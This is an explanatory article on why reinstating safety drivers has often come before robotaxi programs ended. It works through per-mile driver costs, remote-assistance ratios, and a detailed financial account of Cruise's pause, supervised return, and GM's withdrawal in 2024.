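# Why reinstating safety drivers has often preceded the end of robotaxi programs

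## What safety drivers do and what it means to put them back

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and picks up paying passengers on demand. The law-review article *Regulating Robotaxis* defines robotaxis partly by the absence of a driver, and the business plan also depends on that absence. Unlike a taxi fare, a robotaxi fare doesn't have to cover a driver's time, and investors expect that saving to repay years of very expensive development.

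Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began running minivans in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel in October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports, citing Waymo, that nine years later the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. Other programs did not get that far. One operator removed its drivers, had to put them back after something went wrong, and then closed. Others closed, changed hands or paused before they had run a paying service without staff in the car. These different histories do not by themselves show that putting drivers back causes a business to fail.

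Four companies come up in discussions of reinstated safety drivers and robotaxi shutdowns: Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned; Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG); Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded; and Motional, which Hyundai owns. Their cases differ in ways that require a few definitions to explain.

### The job

A safety driver is paid to sit in the driver's seat, watch the automated system and take over if needed. A car driving itself under this watch is in supervised operation. Companies have their own titles for the job, such as "autonomous specialist" at Waymo and "vehicle operator" at Motional, but the work is much the same. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of testing rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes someone who has the right class of license, monitors both the road and the system, and can take over immediately.

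Safety drivers spend most of a shift watching uneventful traffic, ready to brake or steer, and take control when the car does something worrying. Engineers then study those moments. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reported injuries from hard braking among test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

The safety driver prevents crashes and helps the operator produce evidence that the car will not need a safety driver in the future.

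### Taking the driver out

Driverless operation means running on public roads with nobody in the car who can take over the driving. A car with an employee in the back seat still counts as driverless if the employee is only a passenger.

In a post about its San Francisco program, Waymo described how it prepares its cars to drive without a specialist behind the wheel. It tests them in computer simulation, then on closed courses, then on public roads with a specialist who can switch the system off at any time. Its cars drove more than 2.7 million miles in the city this way in 2021, day and night, including in fog and on crowded Saturday nights. Members of the public started riding while the specialist was still aboard. Before removing the specialist, Waymo reviews the hardware (including whether the car can stop safely if a part fails), the software, and operations such as pick-ups and the staff's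 response to reported hazards.

California has turned a similar sequence into law. Under rules the California DMV announced in April (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), a company must test with safety drivers, then test without them, and only then apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for an ordinary car. The company must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle and the organization running it are safe.

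Fifty thousand miles is a low minimum. Waymo's supervised mileage in San Francisco that year was 54 times as much, and Waymo said in the same post that the field had no universally accepted way of measuring safety. The regulator reads the safety case and can refuse it. But the company largely sets its own removal threshold, meaning how sure it must be that the system is ready before it takes the driver out, and it does so under whatever financial pressure it faces.

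### What remote staff can replace

Driverless cars still depend on remote assistance staff, who each cover many cars and advise a car when it is stuck. Typically, the car meets something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure or a blocked pick-up bay, and sends a request, often after slowing or stopping. A remote agent looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The driving software checks the suggestion against current sensor data, then follows or rejects it.

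In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how much power their remote agents have. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only give information or advice and cannot drive the truck (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla wrote that its agents may drive a car themselves, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo was the plainest about the limits, writing that its agents do not watch the cars continuously and that the requests they answer are not designed to help a car avoid a collision in real time.

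Remote staff can supply a safety driver's judgment in slow, puzzling situations, where a few seconds' wait does no harm, but they cannot replace someone ready to brake immediately. Because they step in only when the car asks for help, they also cannot help when the software misreads a scene and keeps driving, which is the failure a safety driver is there to catch.

Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a U.S. National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their agents step in. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the safety driver's job has been eliminated and how much has shifted to remote agents.

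Safety drivers require far more staff than remote agents because each driver covers only one car. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

### After a serious incident

An operator whose car has hurt someone, or has nearly done so, can respond in four ways. The costs differ a good deal:

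- Pause, that is, stop a service or a fleet altogether: the company keeps paying staff who have little to do, and it loses every ride.
- Put safety drivers back: the company needs one driver per car on every shift, and rides can continue for as many cars as it can staff.
- Keep driving without them in fewer places or conditions: the company needs no drivers, and it loses the rides it no longer offers.
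- Change the software and continue: the company spends engineers' time, and it loses no rides unless the fix fails.

Operators combine these measures. Waymo used three in 2026 to address one problem, its cars driving into freeway construction zones. It stopped freeway rides after a run of incidents in May. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported the recall that followed in June. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, not a workshop visit. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. In November, three cars entered another closure, and California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

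Waymo then stopped paid freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Its rides on city streets stayed driverless throughout. The loss was limited because Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). An operator with one city and one kind of road would have much less driverless service left after a similar change.

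How much a pause hurts a company depends mostly on how long it lasts and who can end it. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped all its Bay Area rides in late November 2026 because of a storm forecast. A stop like that costs a few days' fares. Cruise paused its whole fleet in October 2023 and did not resume even supervised driving until the following May.

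Operators don't always choose to reinstate safety drivers. The California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather it drives in. It also issues separate permits for testing with and without a driver, so a company that loses its driverless permit can often keep testing with safety drivers. But California's testing rules have allowed companies to carry the public in test vehicles only for free, so a company that falls back on a testing permit takes on drivers and loses its fares.

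### Three situations that look alike

Reinstatement, in the strict sense, means returning a safety driver to cars that had been running without one, as Cruise did. In an April 2024 post, Cruise (2024) looked back on hundreds of thousands of driverless trips. A month later, it announced that its cars would drive themselves in Phoenix with a safety driver behind the wheel.

In a partial reinstatement, the operator adds a second staff member to a car that already has one, or moves an employee from the passenger seat to the driver's seat. Uber ATG, which had no driverless service to give up, added a second staff member to its cars when it returned to public roads in late 2018, nine months after one of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

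Some services never removed their drivers. Motional put robotaxis on Uber's app in Las Vegas in 2022 with vehicle operators aboard and hoped to remove them in 2023. It missed that date and paused in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026) reported the return in March 2026, with a safety driver in the car at first. Two years earlier, *GM-owned robot taxis will be on the roads again* (2024), an Associated Press story about Cruise in Fortune, also mentioned human safety drivers. The two announcements sound nearly identical, but Cruise was bringing back drivers it had removed, while Motional was resuming a service that had always had them.

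The distinction matters because the companies had different things to lose. An operator that reinstates drivers has to pay their wages, and it also loses time, revenue and confidence. A company in Motional's position pays the wages and suffers the delay. But it has not sold driverless rides to the public, so it has no revenue from them to lose and no driverless service to withdraw.

### The claim, as two chains

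The suspicion that returning drivers kill robotaxi programs contains two separate claims, and they need different evidence.

In the funding chain, an incident forces drivers back into the cars. Each ride then costs more, and profitable driverless service is further away. This shortens the program's runway, the time it can last at its current rate of spending before its cash runs out. The parent company or investor funding the program loses patience, and the program ends.

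An operator that foresees the consequences of reinstating safety drivers has good reason to do almost anything else after an incident, such as patching the software, shrinking the service area, or waiting. The same foresight may also affect when it removes drivers in the first place, though it is not obvious in which direction. A company that dreads going back might keep its drivers longer to be sure. A company that expects funding or pay for reaching a milestone, such as the start of driverless service, might remove them early. Its managers could then find it hard to reverse course because of escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course because one chose it or has already invested in it.

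If the avoidance chain is real, it makes the funding chain harder to test. Operators who avoid reinstating drivers will leave few cases to study, and those few will come disproportionately from companies in such deep trouble that they had no alternative. Closures would then often follow reinstatement even if the drivers' wages had nothing to do with it. A bad enough crash can also scare off a backer directly, whether or not the operator reinstates drivers.

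The four cases give the funding chain less to work with than the bare list of names suggests.

| Program | Drivers removed? | Drivers put back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Yes, including on paid rides | Yes, from May 2024, after a pause | GM ended robotaxi funding in December 2024 |
| Uber ATG | No | Partly: a second staff member joined the first in 2018 | Uber sold the unit to Aurora; the deal was announced in December 2020 |
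| Argo AI | Only in tests, from May 2022 | No | Closed in October 2022 |
| Motional | In tests announced in February 2021; on paid rides only from 2 December 2026 | Not on paid rides, which had always had them: it paused in 2024 and resumed with drivers | Operating |

Argo AI (2022) announced driverless operations in Miami and Austin, but *Argo AI to Run Driverless Robotaxis in Austin and Miami* (Hope, 2022) noted that the cars ran only during daytime business hours and carried employees, not customers. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Motional's cars were carrying Uber customers with nobody at the wheel, which makes it hard to treat safety drivers as a sign that a program is about to end.

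That leaves Cruise as the only program that removed its safety drivers from a paying service, put them back and then closed. Even in that case, GM had cut a billion dollars from the budget before the drivers returned. When GM withdrew altogether, it cited the time and money needed to scale up and a more competitive market, according to ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024). By then, Cruise had already begun removing some of the drivers again; Fortune (2024) reported in October that it had restarted limited driverless testing in Houston.

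## What a safety driver costs per car and per mile

GM blamed the time and money that scaling up would take. Safety drivers' pay is only one part of that money, but it comes back on the day the drivers do, and four numbers are enough to estimate it:

> cost per paid mile = (staff in the car × hourly cost of each) ÷ (average speed × share of miles with a paying rider)

"Staff in the car" means the employees aboard to supervise, usually one, or two under the arrangement Uber ATG adopted in 2018. The hourly cost is everything the operator spends to keep one of them in the seat for an hour, including wages, payroll taxes, benefits, training, paid breaks and, if the driver works for a contractor, the contractor's margin. Average speed is the miles a car covers divided by the hours someone sits in it. Those hours include time spent at red lights, charging and waiting for a booking, so the average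 is far lower than a typical speedometer reading. The last quantity is the share of miles driven with a paying passenger aboard. Robotaxis drive the rest without a passenger, on the way to a pick-up or a depot, or circulating until someone books.

Suppose a driver costs $35 an hour, the car averages 12 miles per hour, and 55% of its miles are paid. The car then covers 6.6 paid miles an hour, so the driver costs $5.30 per paid mile. A second staff member raises that to $10.60. A remote assistant who also costs $35 an hour but covers 40 cars adds about $0.13.

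Keeping a safety driver in one car for 16 hours a day takes 5,840 hours a year and costs about $204,000. Safety drivers for a fleet of 500 cars would cost $102 million a year. Since a full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, each car needs 2.8 drivers on the payroll, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

### How good the inputs are

Waymo's figures provide a check on the speed. In February 2026, the company reported that its 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. That averages 12 miles per hour over an assumed 16-hour day. If a car needed a driver for 20 hours to cover the same 190 miles, the cost per mile would rise by a quarter. An operator short of drivers would therefore staff its cars only at the busiest times.

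California publishes data on the share of miles that are paid. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the state regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2026 and found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. With these figures, the formula gives a safety driver cost of $5.60 per paid mile, up from $4.95, so the cost would have risen 13% in three months at the same wage. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for the extra empty driving, including a fleet growing faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory.

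According to the same data, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter to complete 4.08 million rides. That is a little over eight miles per ride, with a passenger aboard for 4.25 of them. At 12 miles per hour, those eight miles take 41 minutes, so a safety driver would add about $24 to the cost of each ride.

The hourly cost is the weakest input because the $35 is an assumption about the full cost of employing someone, not a published wage. Each $5 change in it moves the result by about 80 cents, so a driver would cost $4.00 per paid mile at $25 an hour and $8.00 at $50.

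Breaks raise the cost of a safety driver. In a reply to Senator Markey published with Interiano's letter for Aurora, the robotaxi company May Mobility described shifts for its remote staff of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. Safety drivers on the same schedule would cost 12% more per hour of driving than their hourly pay. Some of Waymo's spending on drivers probably also covers another company's overhead, because its reply listed professional drivers who validate its technology among the jobs that its operations partners support.

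### Against the fare

A safety driver at $5.60 per paid mile costs more than the whole trip did in the forecasts that persuaded carmakers to invest. Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* reported GM's 2019 estimate that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and would cost about $1 without one. Fares have changed since then, but even if they had doubled to $6, nearly all of the money would go to the safety driver, leaving little for electricity and insurance.

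At the same speed and the same share of paid miles, $3 a mile brings in about $19 an hour. Ride-hailing companies can pay drivers out of that because a driver who earns by the trip isn't paid for time between bookings and usually supplies the car as well. A robotaxi company can't, because it has to pay a safety driver for the full hour whether or not anybody books.

MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) recorded that Pony.ai's newest cars, which run without drivers, had broken even in Guangzhou, meaning that a car's income covered the cost of running it. Each brought in about 299 yuan ($43) a day from 23 rides, or about 19 yuan (less than $3) an hour if it worked 16 hours. In Shenzhen, the daily record was 394 yuan per car, according to Pony AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Drivers cost much less in China than in the United States, but a car that only just breaks even doesn't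 earn enough to cover a driver's wages as well.

WeRide obtained a driverless commercial permit in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. In its annual results, WeRide (2026) credited the end of the requirement for an in-car safety officer with enabling its fleet there to break even. The claim comes from a company selling its shares, but it agrees with the arithmetic. WeRide as a whole still had an operating loss of $264 million in 2025, because what its fleets earn doesn't come close to covering the cost of its engineers. The cost of a safety driver can determine whether one more car makes or loses money, but the company may lose money either way.

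### Two cost models

Academic estimates of what robotaxis cost disagree mostly about how much human supervision a car without a driver still needs.

Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez of MIT used data on car ownership and taxi companies in San Francisco to estimate what robotaxis would cost there. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* reports their estimate as $1.58 to $6.01 per mile, compared with 72 cents for owning a conventional car. They priced the vehicle at only $15,000, which they admitted was unrealistically low. The large costs were a $250,000 taxi medallion (the license that a city requires of a conventional cab), $9,600 a year for insurance, and $211,662 a year for safety oversight by remote staff.

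That last figure is enough to staff one desk around the clock at about $24 an hour, and it's slightly more than the $204,000 estimated above for a driver's seat. The cost per car then depends on how many cars share the desk. At the mileage of Waymo's fleet, oversight would cost about $5.85 per paid mile for a car with its own desk, 58 cents if ten cars shared one, and 15 cents if 40 did. In the model itself, expanding the fleet beyond around ten cars brought no further savings.

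Nunes and Hernandez assumed that robotaxis would carry passengers 52% of the time, as San Francisco's taxis did. Waymo's share of occupied miles in the latest California data is almost exactly the same. To compete with car ownership, an operator would have to raise that share by about 30% through shared rides or accept 37% less profit. In *Harvard Business Review*, the two researchers compared robotaxis with older cars and found that robotaxis could match them only if remote operators earned well below the minimum wage, Axios reported.

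Parts of this analysis are now less convincing. Including a medallion in a robotaxi's costs was always doubtful, and operators now report far leaner remote staffing than one desk for every ten cars. The private car is also a harsh comparison, since a robotaxi company can do good business by charging less than taxis. But the finding about oversight still holds for a reinstated safety driver, who in effect supervises a single car.

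*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares robotaxis with traditional taxis, using a bottom-up cost model of each service. The models draw on company and regulatory documents, observations of robotaxi services open to the public, and interviews with 27 experts in operations and regulation. According to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024), Nurullaeva also used web scraping to gather data from existing taxi companies.

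In their model, robotaxis have lower operating costs than taxis, though labor remains a large expense. If robotaxis replaced taxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay better.

*Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, describes these workers based on 11 robotaxi rides and interviews with 13 experts. They include technicians who clean and charge the cars, remote assistants, and field agents, many of them former safety drivers, who drive out when a car breaks down or crashes. An operator that reinstates drivers can save a little on remote assistants and field agents, because someone in the car can change its route or talk to the police, but it still has to clean and charge the cars. At one remote assistant per 40 cars, it can save at most about 13 cents a mile on remote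 help.

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston also found that, of the inputs they tested, the share of time in use and annual mileage mattered most, since they determine how many paid miles an operator can spread its costs over. The number of vehicles per worker mattered a great deal when it was low, but firms reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

The formula explains that pattern. With the California figure for paid miles, supervision costs $5.60 per paid mile at one car per worker, $2.80 at two, 56 cents at ten and 14 cents at 40. Most of the saving comes from the first few cars. Going from ten cars per remote assistant to 40 is technically impressive, but it saves only 42 cents per paid mile. If the company then puts safety drivers back, it returns to one car per worker and its supervision cost rises by $5.46 per paid mile, thirteen times that saving.

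### How thinly remote staff are spread

Disclosures since 2025 show that the companies have moved far from one worker per car. On its first-quarter 2025 earnings call, Pony AI told investors that one remote assistant could monitor up to 20 cars. On the next call, it expected to reach 30 by the end of the year, according to AllMind's *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). WeRide went from ten cars per assistant in 2024 to 40 by March 2026 and told investors that the change made labor cost "marginal."

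Waymo's ratio of operators to vehicles is harder to determine because the company told Markey that it was confidential. The estimate of 43 cars per agent counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging, so each agent covers fewer cars on the road. Definitions probably also vary among the companies. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion much, because the difference between 20 and 43 cars per assistant changes the cost by about 15 cents per paid mile.

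California's data suggest why such ratios are workable. In the quarter, Hubbard counted 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car driving 190 miles a day would stop for help about once. Agents also answer requests from cars that haven't stopped, so the stops understate their workload. But Waymo told Markey that a typical exchange lasts seconds and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. Remote help therefore takes perhaps a few minutes of an agent's time per car each day, compared with 16 hours of a safety driver's.

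Waymo also told the Senate that requests per mile had fallen substantially over time. The rate of stops in California, a narrower measure, was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026. That rate held steady per mile rather than per ride, so cars need help on empty trips too. A fleet that drives more empty miles therefore needs more remote help for the same number of passengers.

These numbers can be used to estimate how full reinstatement would have changed Waymo's labor costs in February 2026. At $35 an hour, keeping 70 remote agents on duty around the clock would cost about $21 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. At the same wage, safety drivers for 3,000 cars running 16 hours a day would cost $613 million a year, or 29 times as much.

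### From fifty cars to twenty thousand

A safety driver costs the same per mile in a small fleet as in a large one, so total driver pay grows in proportion to the fleet. A company developing a self-driving car employs roughly the same number of engineers whether it has 50 cars or 500, and with 50 the drivers' pay is small compared with the engineers' salaries. At the fares discussed above, expanding the fleet doesn't help cover the drivers' pay, because each additional supervised mile loses money.

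The table assumes $35 an hour and 16 hours a day, with remote assistants working the same hours and covering 40 cars each.

| Cars | Full-time drivers needed | Drivers, per year | Remote assistants instead, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | $10 million | $0.3 million |
| 500 | 1,400 | $102 million | $2.6 million |
| 4,000 | 11,200 | $818 million | $20 million |
| 20,000 | 56,000 | $4.1 billion | $102 million |

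A fleet of fifty cars is a test program. Its drivers would cost $10 million, which is about a twentieth of WeRide's 2025 research and development budget and a hundredth of what GM cut from Cruise's budget before Cruise's safety drivers returned. A backer that gives up on a program of that size is unlikely to do so because of drivers' wages.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It had just borrowed $5 billion, partly to pay for the new cars. Paying safety drivers for 20,000 cars would use up the whole loan in about 15 months. Waymo also has an interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which would double the potential cost of drivers in about ten weeks.

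Pony.ai has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its unaudited third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), put its fleet at 2,768 robotaxis on September 30. At 30 cars per assistant, about 92 people could support all of them at once. With a safety driver in each car, Pony.ai would have to find enough people to keep 2,768 on duty. Even remote staff take time to train, and Motional told Markey that it trains its own for about 60 days.

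No operator with thousands of cars would pay for safety drivers in all of them, because parking most of the cars is cheaper. At a fare of $3 a mile, GM's old figure, a supervised car loses $2.60 on every paid mile before any other running cost, while a parked car loses only what it costs to own and store. A sensible operator would send out supervised cars only where the miles provided something besides the fare, such as evidence for a regulator or a presence in a city it didn't want to leave.

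Gathering safety evidence with drivers in the cars is cheap. California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles takes about 4,200 hours at 12 miles per hour and costs about $146,000 in drivers' pay. At the same rate, Waymo's 2.7 million supervised miles in San Francisco in 2021 would have cost about $8 million. An operator that has had to reinstate its drivers can therefore afford to use a small fleet to gather the evidence it needs to remove them again. Meanwhile, most of its cars earn nothing, and it still has to pay its engineers.

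## How returning to supervised driving used up Cruise's time and money

Cruise spent its last seven months as a robotaxi company with a few supervised cars on the road, no fares and a large engineering payroll. In the fall of 2023, it had been selling driverless rides across San Francisco and running cars in Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami. It had 950 cars and about 4,000 employees at the time, according to a critical Wolf Street blog post, *GM Shuts Down its Misbegotten Robotaxi Money-Pit after Acquiring Cruise in 2016* (2024).

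### The crash and the pause

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A safety driver would probably have realized that someone was under the car and kept it still.

Cruise's reports to regulators made things worse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, reached a settlement with Cruise in 2024. According to that settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video of the crash and its aftermath on October 3. Neither its written report that day nor its follow-up report on October 11 mentioned the dragging, which Cruise first described in a report on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about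 the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October, saying that the cars were a danger to the public. Cruise then paused its driverless, supervised and manual driving nationwide, according to General Motors' annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*). Pausing supervised and manual driving meant giving up the cheapest way to gather evidence on public roads. *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (Chapman, 2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash.

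Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive, resigned in November. The company later fired nine executives and laid off a quarter of its workforce, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM took closer control of Cruise and replaced many of the departed executives with people who had closer ties to GM, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

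### A handful of cars

In February 2024, Cruise planned to return to Dallas and Houston with fewer than ten cars in each city. It gave The Washington Times no date for carrying passengers and said it first had to "rebuild trust with regulators and the public."

Cruise returned to the road in stages, starting in April, when people drove its cars by hand around Phoenix to map the streets and, Cruise said at the time, to compare what the software perceived with what trained drivers did. Supervised driving began there in May. Three cars arrived in Dallas in early June, where people again drove them at first, according to Ubergizmo (2024). Three more went to Houston a week later. In Axios' *Cruise eases back into Houston* (2024), a Cruise spokesperson said the fleet would "stay pretty small" and described the approach as slow and steady.

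Cruise returned to California last. In September, it said it would bring at most five cars to Sunnyvale and Mountain View that fall, and none to San Francisco, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Robotaxis Returning to California After Accident*. The returning cars did not carry paying passengers anywhere.

Cruise still had staff in the cars during the limited driverless testing that GM reported in October. *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat in some Houston tests* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Cruise had moved the safety drivers in some Houston cars to the front passenger seat, where they could still stop the car. This was progress toward a driverless service, since nobody sat ready to steer, but it saved no wages because Cruise still had to pay someone to ride in each car.

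### The drivers' wages

Cruise described using one safety driver per car. An estimate of 35 cars, with ten in each of Cruise's three cities and five in California, is probably too high. Drivers for that many cars would cost about $7.2 million a year at the $35 an hour and 16 hours a day used earlier.

The hourly figure of $35 is probably generous too. In an undated recruiting notice, Cruise offered contract workers starting pay of $18.50 an hour in Phoenix and $22 in San Francisco, which would leave plenty of room for benefits and the staffing agencies' margin. The notice did not specify the jobs, so it is only a rough guide.

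GM reported $1.96 billion of expenses at Cruise in 2024, excluding special charges. Safety drivers accounted for less than 0.4% of that. Even staffing 100 cars with two people each would have cost only $41 million, or about 2%.

Driver wages were small because the fleet was small, and Cruise may have kept it small partly to avoid a larger wage bill. Putting one driver in each of the 950 cars would have cost $194 million a year, a tenth of the 2024 expenses and enough to discourage a company that was already cutting staff. But wages were probably not the main constraint, since Cruise could have afforded drivers for far more than 35 cars. It also had other reasons to start small: it had lost its permits in its main market, and it had told the public that it would expand only as the cars met safety benchmarks. GM had cut Cruise's budget by a billion dollars, about five times the cost of drivers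 for the whole fleet.

Cruise's losses also fell after the drivers came back. GM spent about $500 million on Cruise in the second quarter of 2024, when supervised driving resumed, $100 million less than a year earlier, according to ABC News' *With US vehicle prices averaging near $50K, General Motors sees 2nd-quarter profits rise*. In the third quarter, Cruise lost $435 million, down from $791 million in the same quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the crash. Its annual rate of loss fell from more than $3 billion while its cars ran without drivers to little more than half that once the drivers had returned.

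### Fares, fines and a year of salaries

Cruise earned little from fares. GM reported $102 million of revenue for Cruise in 2023 but classed most of it as interest and other non-operating income. Fares therefore came to less than $51 million, under 2% of Cruise's expenses that year. Cruise sold no rides in 2024, yet its reported revenue rose to $257 million.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had at one point hoped that Cruise would bring in $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion of new revenue by 2030. Losing those future sales would not show up in any year's accounts, but a backer deciding whether to keep funding Cruise will care more about them than about last year's revenue.

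The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 under an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice in which it admitted submitting a false report, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. The injured woman received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist (2024). Together, these payments total between $10 million and $14 million, before lawyers' fees.

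Keeping the company running cost far more than paying the safety drivers. GM's annual report describes Cruise's expenses as mostly "people-related costs," which in practice meant engineers, managers and support staff who were paid whether or not the cars earned revenue. At its 2024 rate, Cruise spent about $5.4 million a day. Less than a day and a half of that spending would have paid the drivers of all 35 cars for a year.

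The table covers the period from the pause in late October 2023 to GM's withdrawal on December 10, 2024. The figures for drivers and running costs are estimates based on the assumptions above.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Safety drivers, from mid-May 2024 | about $4 million |
| Fines and the settlement with the pedestrian | $10 million to $14 million |
| Fares, if they had stayed at the 2023 level | less than $60 million |
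| Charge for restructuring after the pause | $529 million |
| Charge for shelving the Origin | $631 million |
| Engineering and other running costs | about $2.2 billion |

Only part of the $2.2 billion can be blamed on the crash. Cruise's expenses were just as high in 2022, when its service was growing. GM would have paid most of the same salaries if nothing had gone wrong, but it would have had a growing driverless service in return.

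Cruise's engineers also kept improving the cars while the cars earned nothing. NHTSA had been investigating the cars since 2022 for braking too hard and getting stuck in traffic. It examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled its software in August 2024, and NHTSA closed the case that month after data showed less hard braking, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2024).

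About half of the delay came before Cruise reinstated any safety drivers. For some 200 days, from late October to mid-May, none of its cars drove themselves on a public road. At its 2024 rate of spending, Cruise spent about $1.1 billion in that time. The supervised phase lasted 211 days and cost about as much. If Cruise had gone straight from driverless rides to supervised driving, it would have paid a few million dollars more in wages and might have saved half a year. Regulators and the public probably would not have accepted that so soon after the crash.

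Another cost came from the Origin, a van-like robotaxi that GM had designed without a steering wheel or pedals and shelved indefinitely in June 2024. In General Motors' *Q2 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024), Barra gave two reasons for switching to the next Chevrolet Bolt. Regulators had not settled how to treat a vehicle with such an unusual design, and each Bolt would cost much less. She did not mention safety drivers, but they could not take over driving in a vehicle without a steering wheel, so it would be of little use to a company that expected to spend a year or more in supervised operation. GM recorded most of the $631 million as a non-cash charge, so it used up little of Cruise's cash, but Cruise would have to wait for another car before it could expand.

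### How long the cash would last

Cruise had $1.3 billion available at the end of 2023. Its operations used $2.2 billion in cash during 2024, or about $183 million a month, so without new money it would have run out in early August.

GM lent Cruise $850 million in June 2024 and could convert the debt into a larger stake. At Cruise's rate of spending, the loan covered four to five months. Cruise had $300 million left at the end of the year, enough for about seven weeks. That is consistent with Transport Topics' report that the loan would last into the first quarter of 2025.

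Cash use is a better measure of Cruise's spending than the losses GM reported. Between 2023 and 2024, Cruise's adjusted loss, which excludes special charges, fell from $2.7 billion to $1.7 billion, but its operations used $300 million more cash. Pay probably explains part of the difference. Share awards accounted for about $400 million of Cruise's costs in 2023 and almost nothing in 2024. The company was also making restructuring payments.

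GM also supported Cruise in a less visible way, by letting it put off repaying GM for engineering work, capital spending and restructuring costs. By December, the deferred bills had reached $1.3 billion. Cruise also owed GM's finance arm $400 million for cars.

GM could have kept funding Cruise. It held $21.7 billion in cash and securities in its automotive business at the end of 2024, and it spent $7.1 billion that year buying back its own shares. In June, the same month as the loan to Cruise, its board authorized up to $6 billion of further buybacks. Cruise's adjusted loss fell from 22% of GM's adjusted profit in 2023 to 11% in 2024. The funding ended because GM decided not to extend it, at a time when Cruise was costing less than before.

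### GM's reasons for stopping

Through the summer and fall, GM's public statements gave little sign of an exit. Barra told shareholders in July that the company's vision for autonomous cars was unchanged. In August, Cruise agreed to offer rides through Uber's app from 2025, according to Government Technology (2024). But when GM published its results in October, it said it had not determined when Cruise would return to driverless commercial service, and it would not commit to investors that Cruise would meet the 2025 target in the Uber deal.

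GM announced on December 10 that it would stop funding the robotaxi work and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to develop driver assistance for privately owned cars. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) put the expected saving at more than $1 billion a year. Safety drivers for 35 cars would account for less than 1% of that saving.

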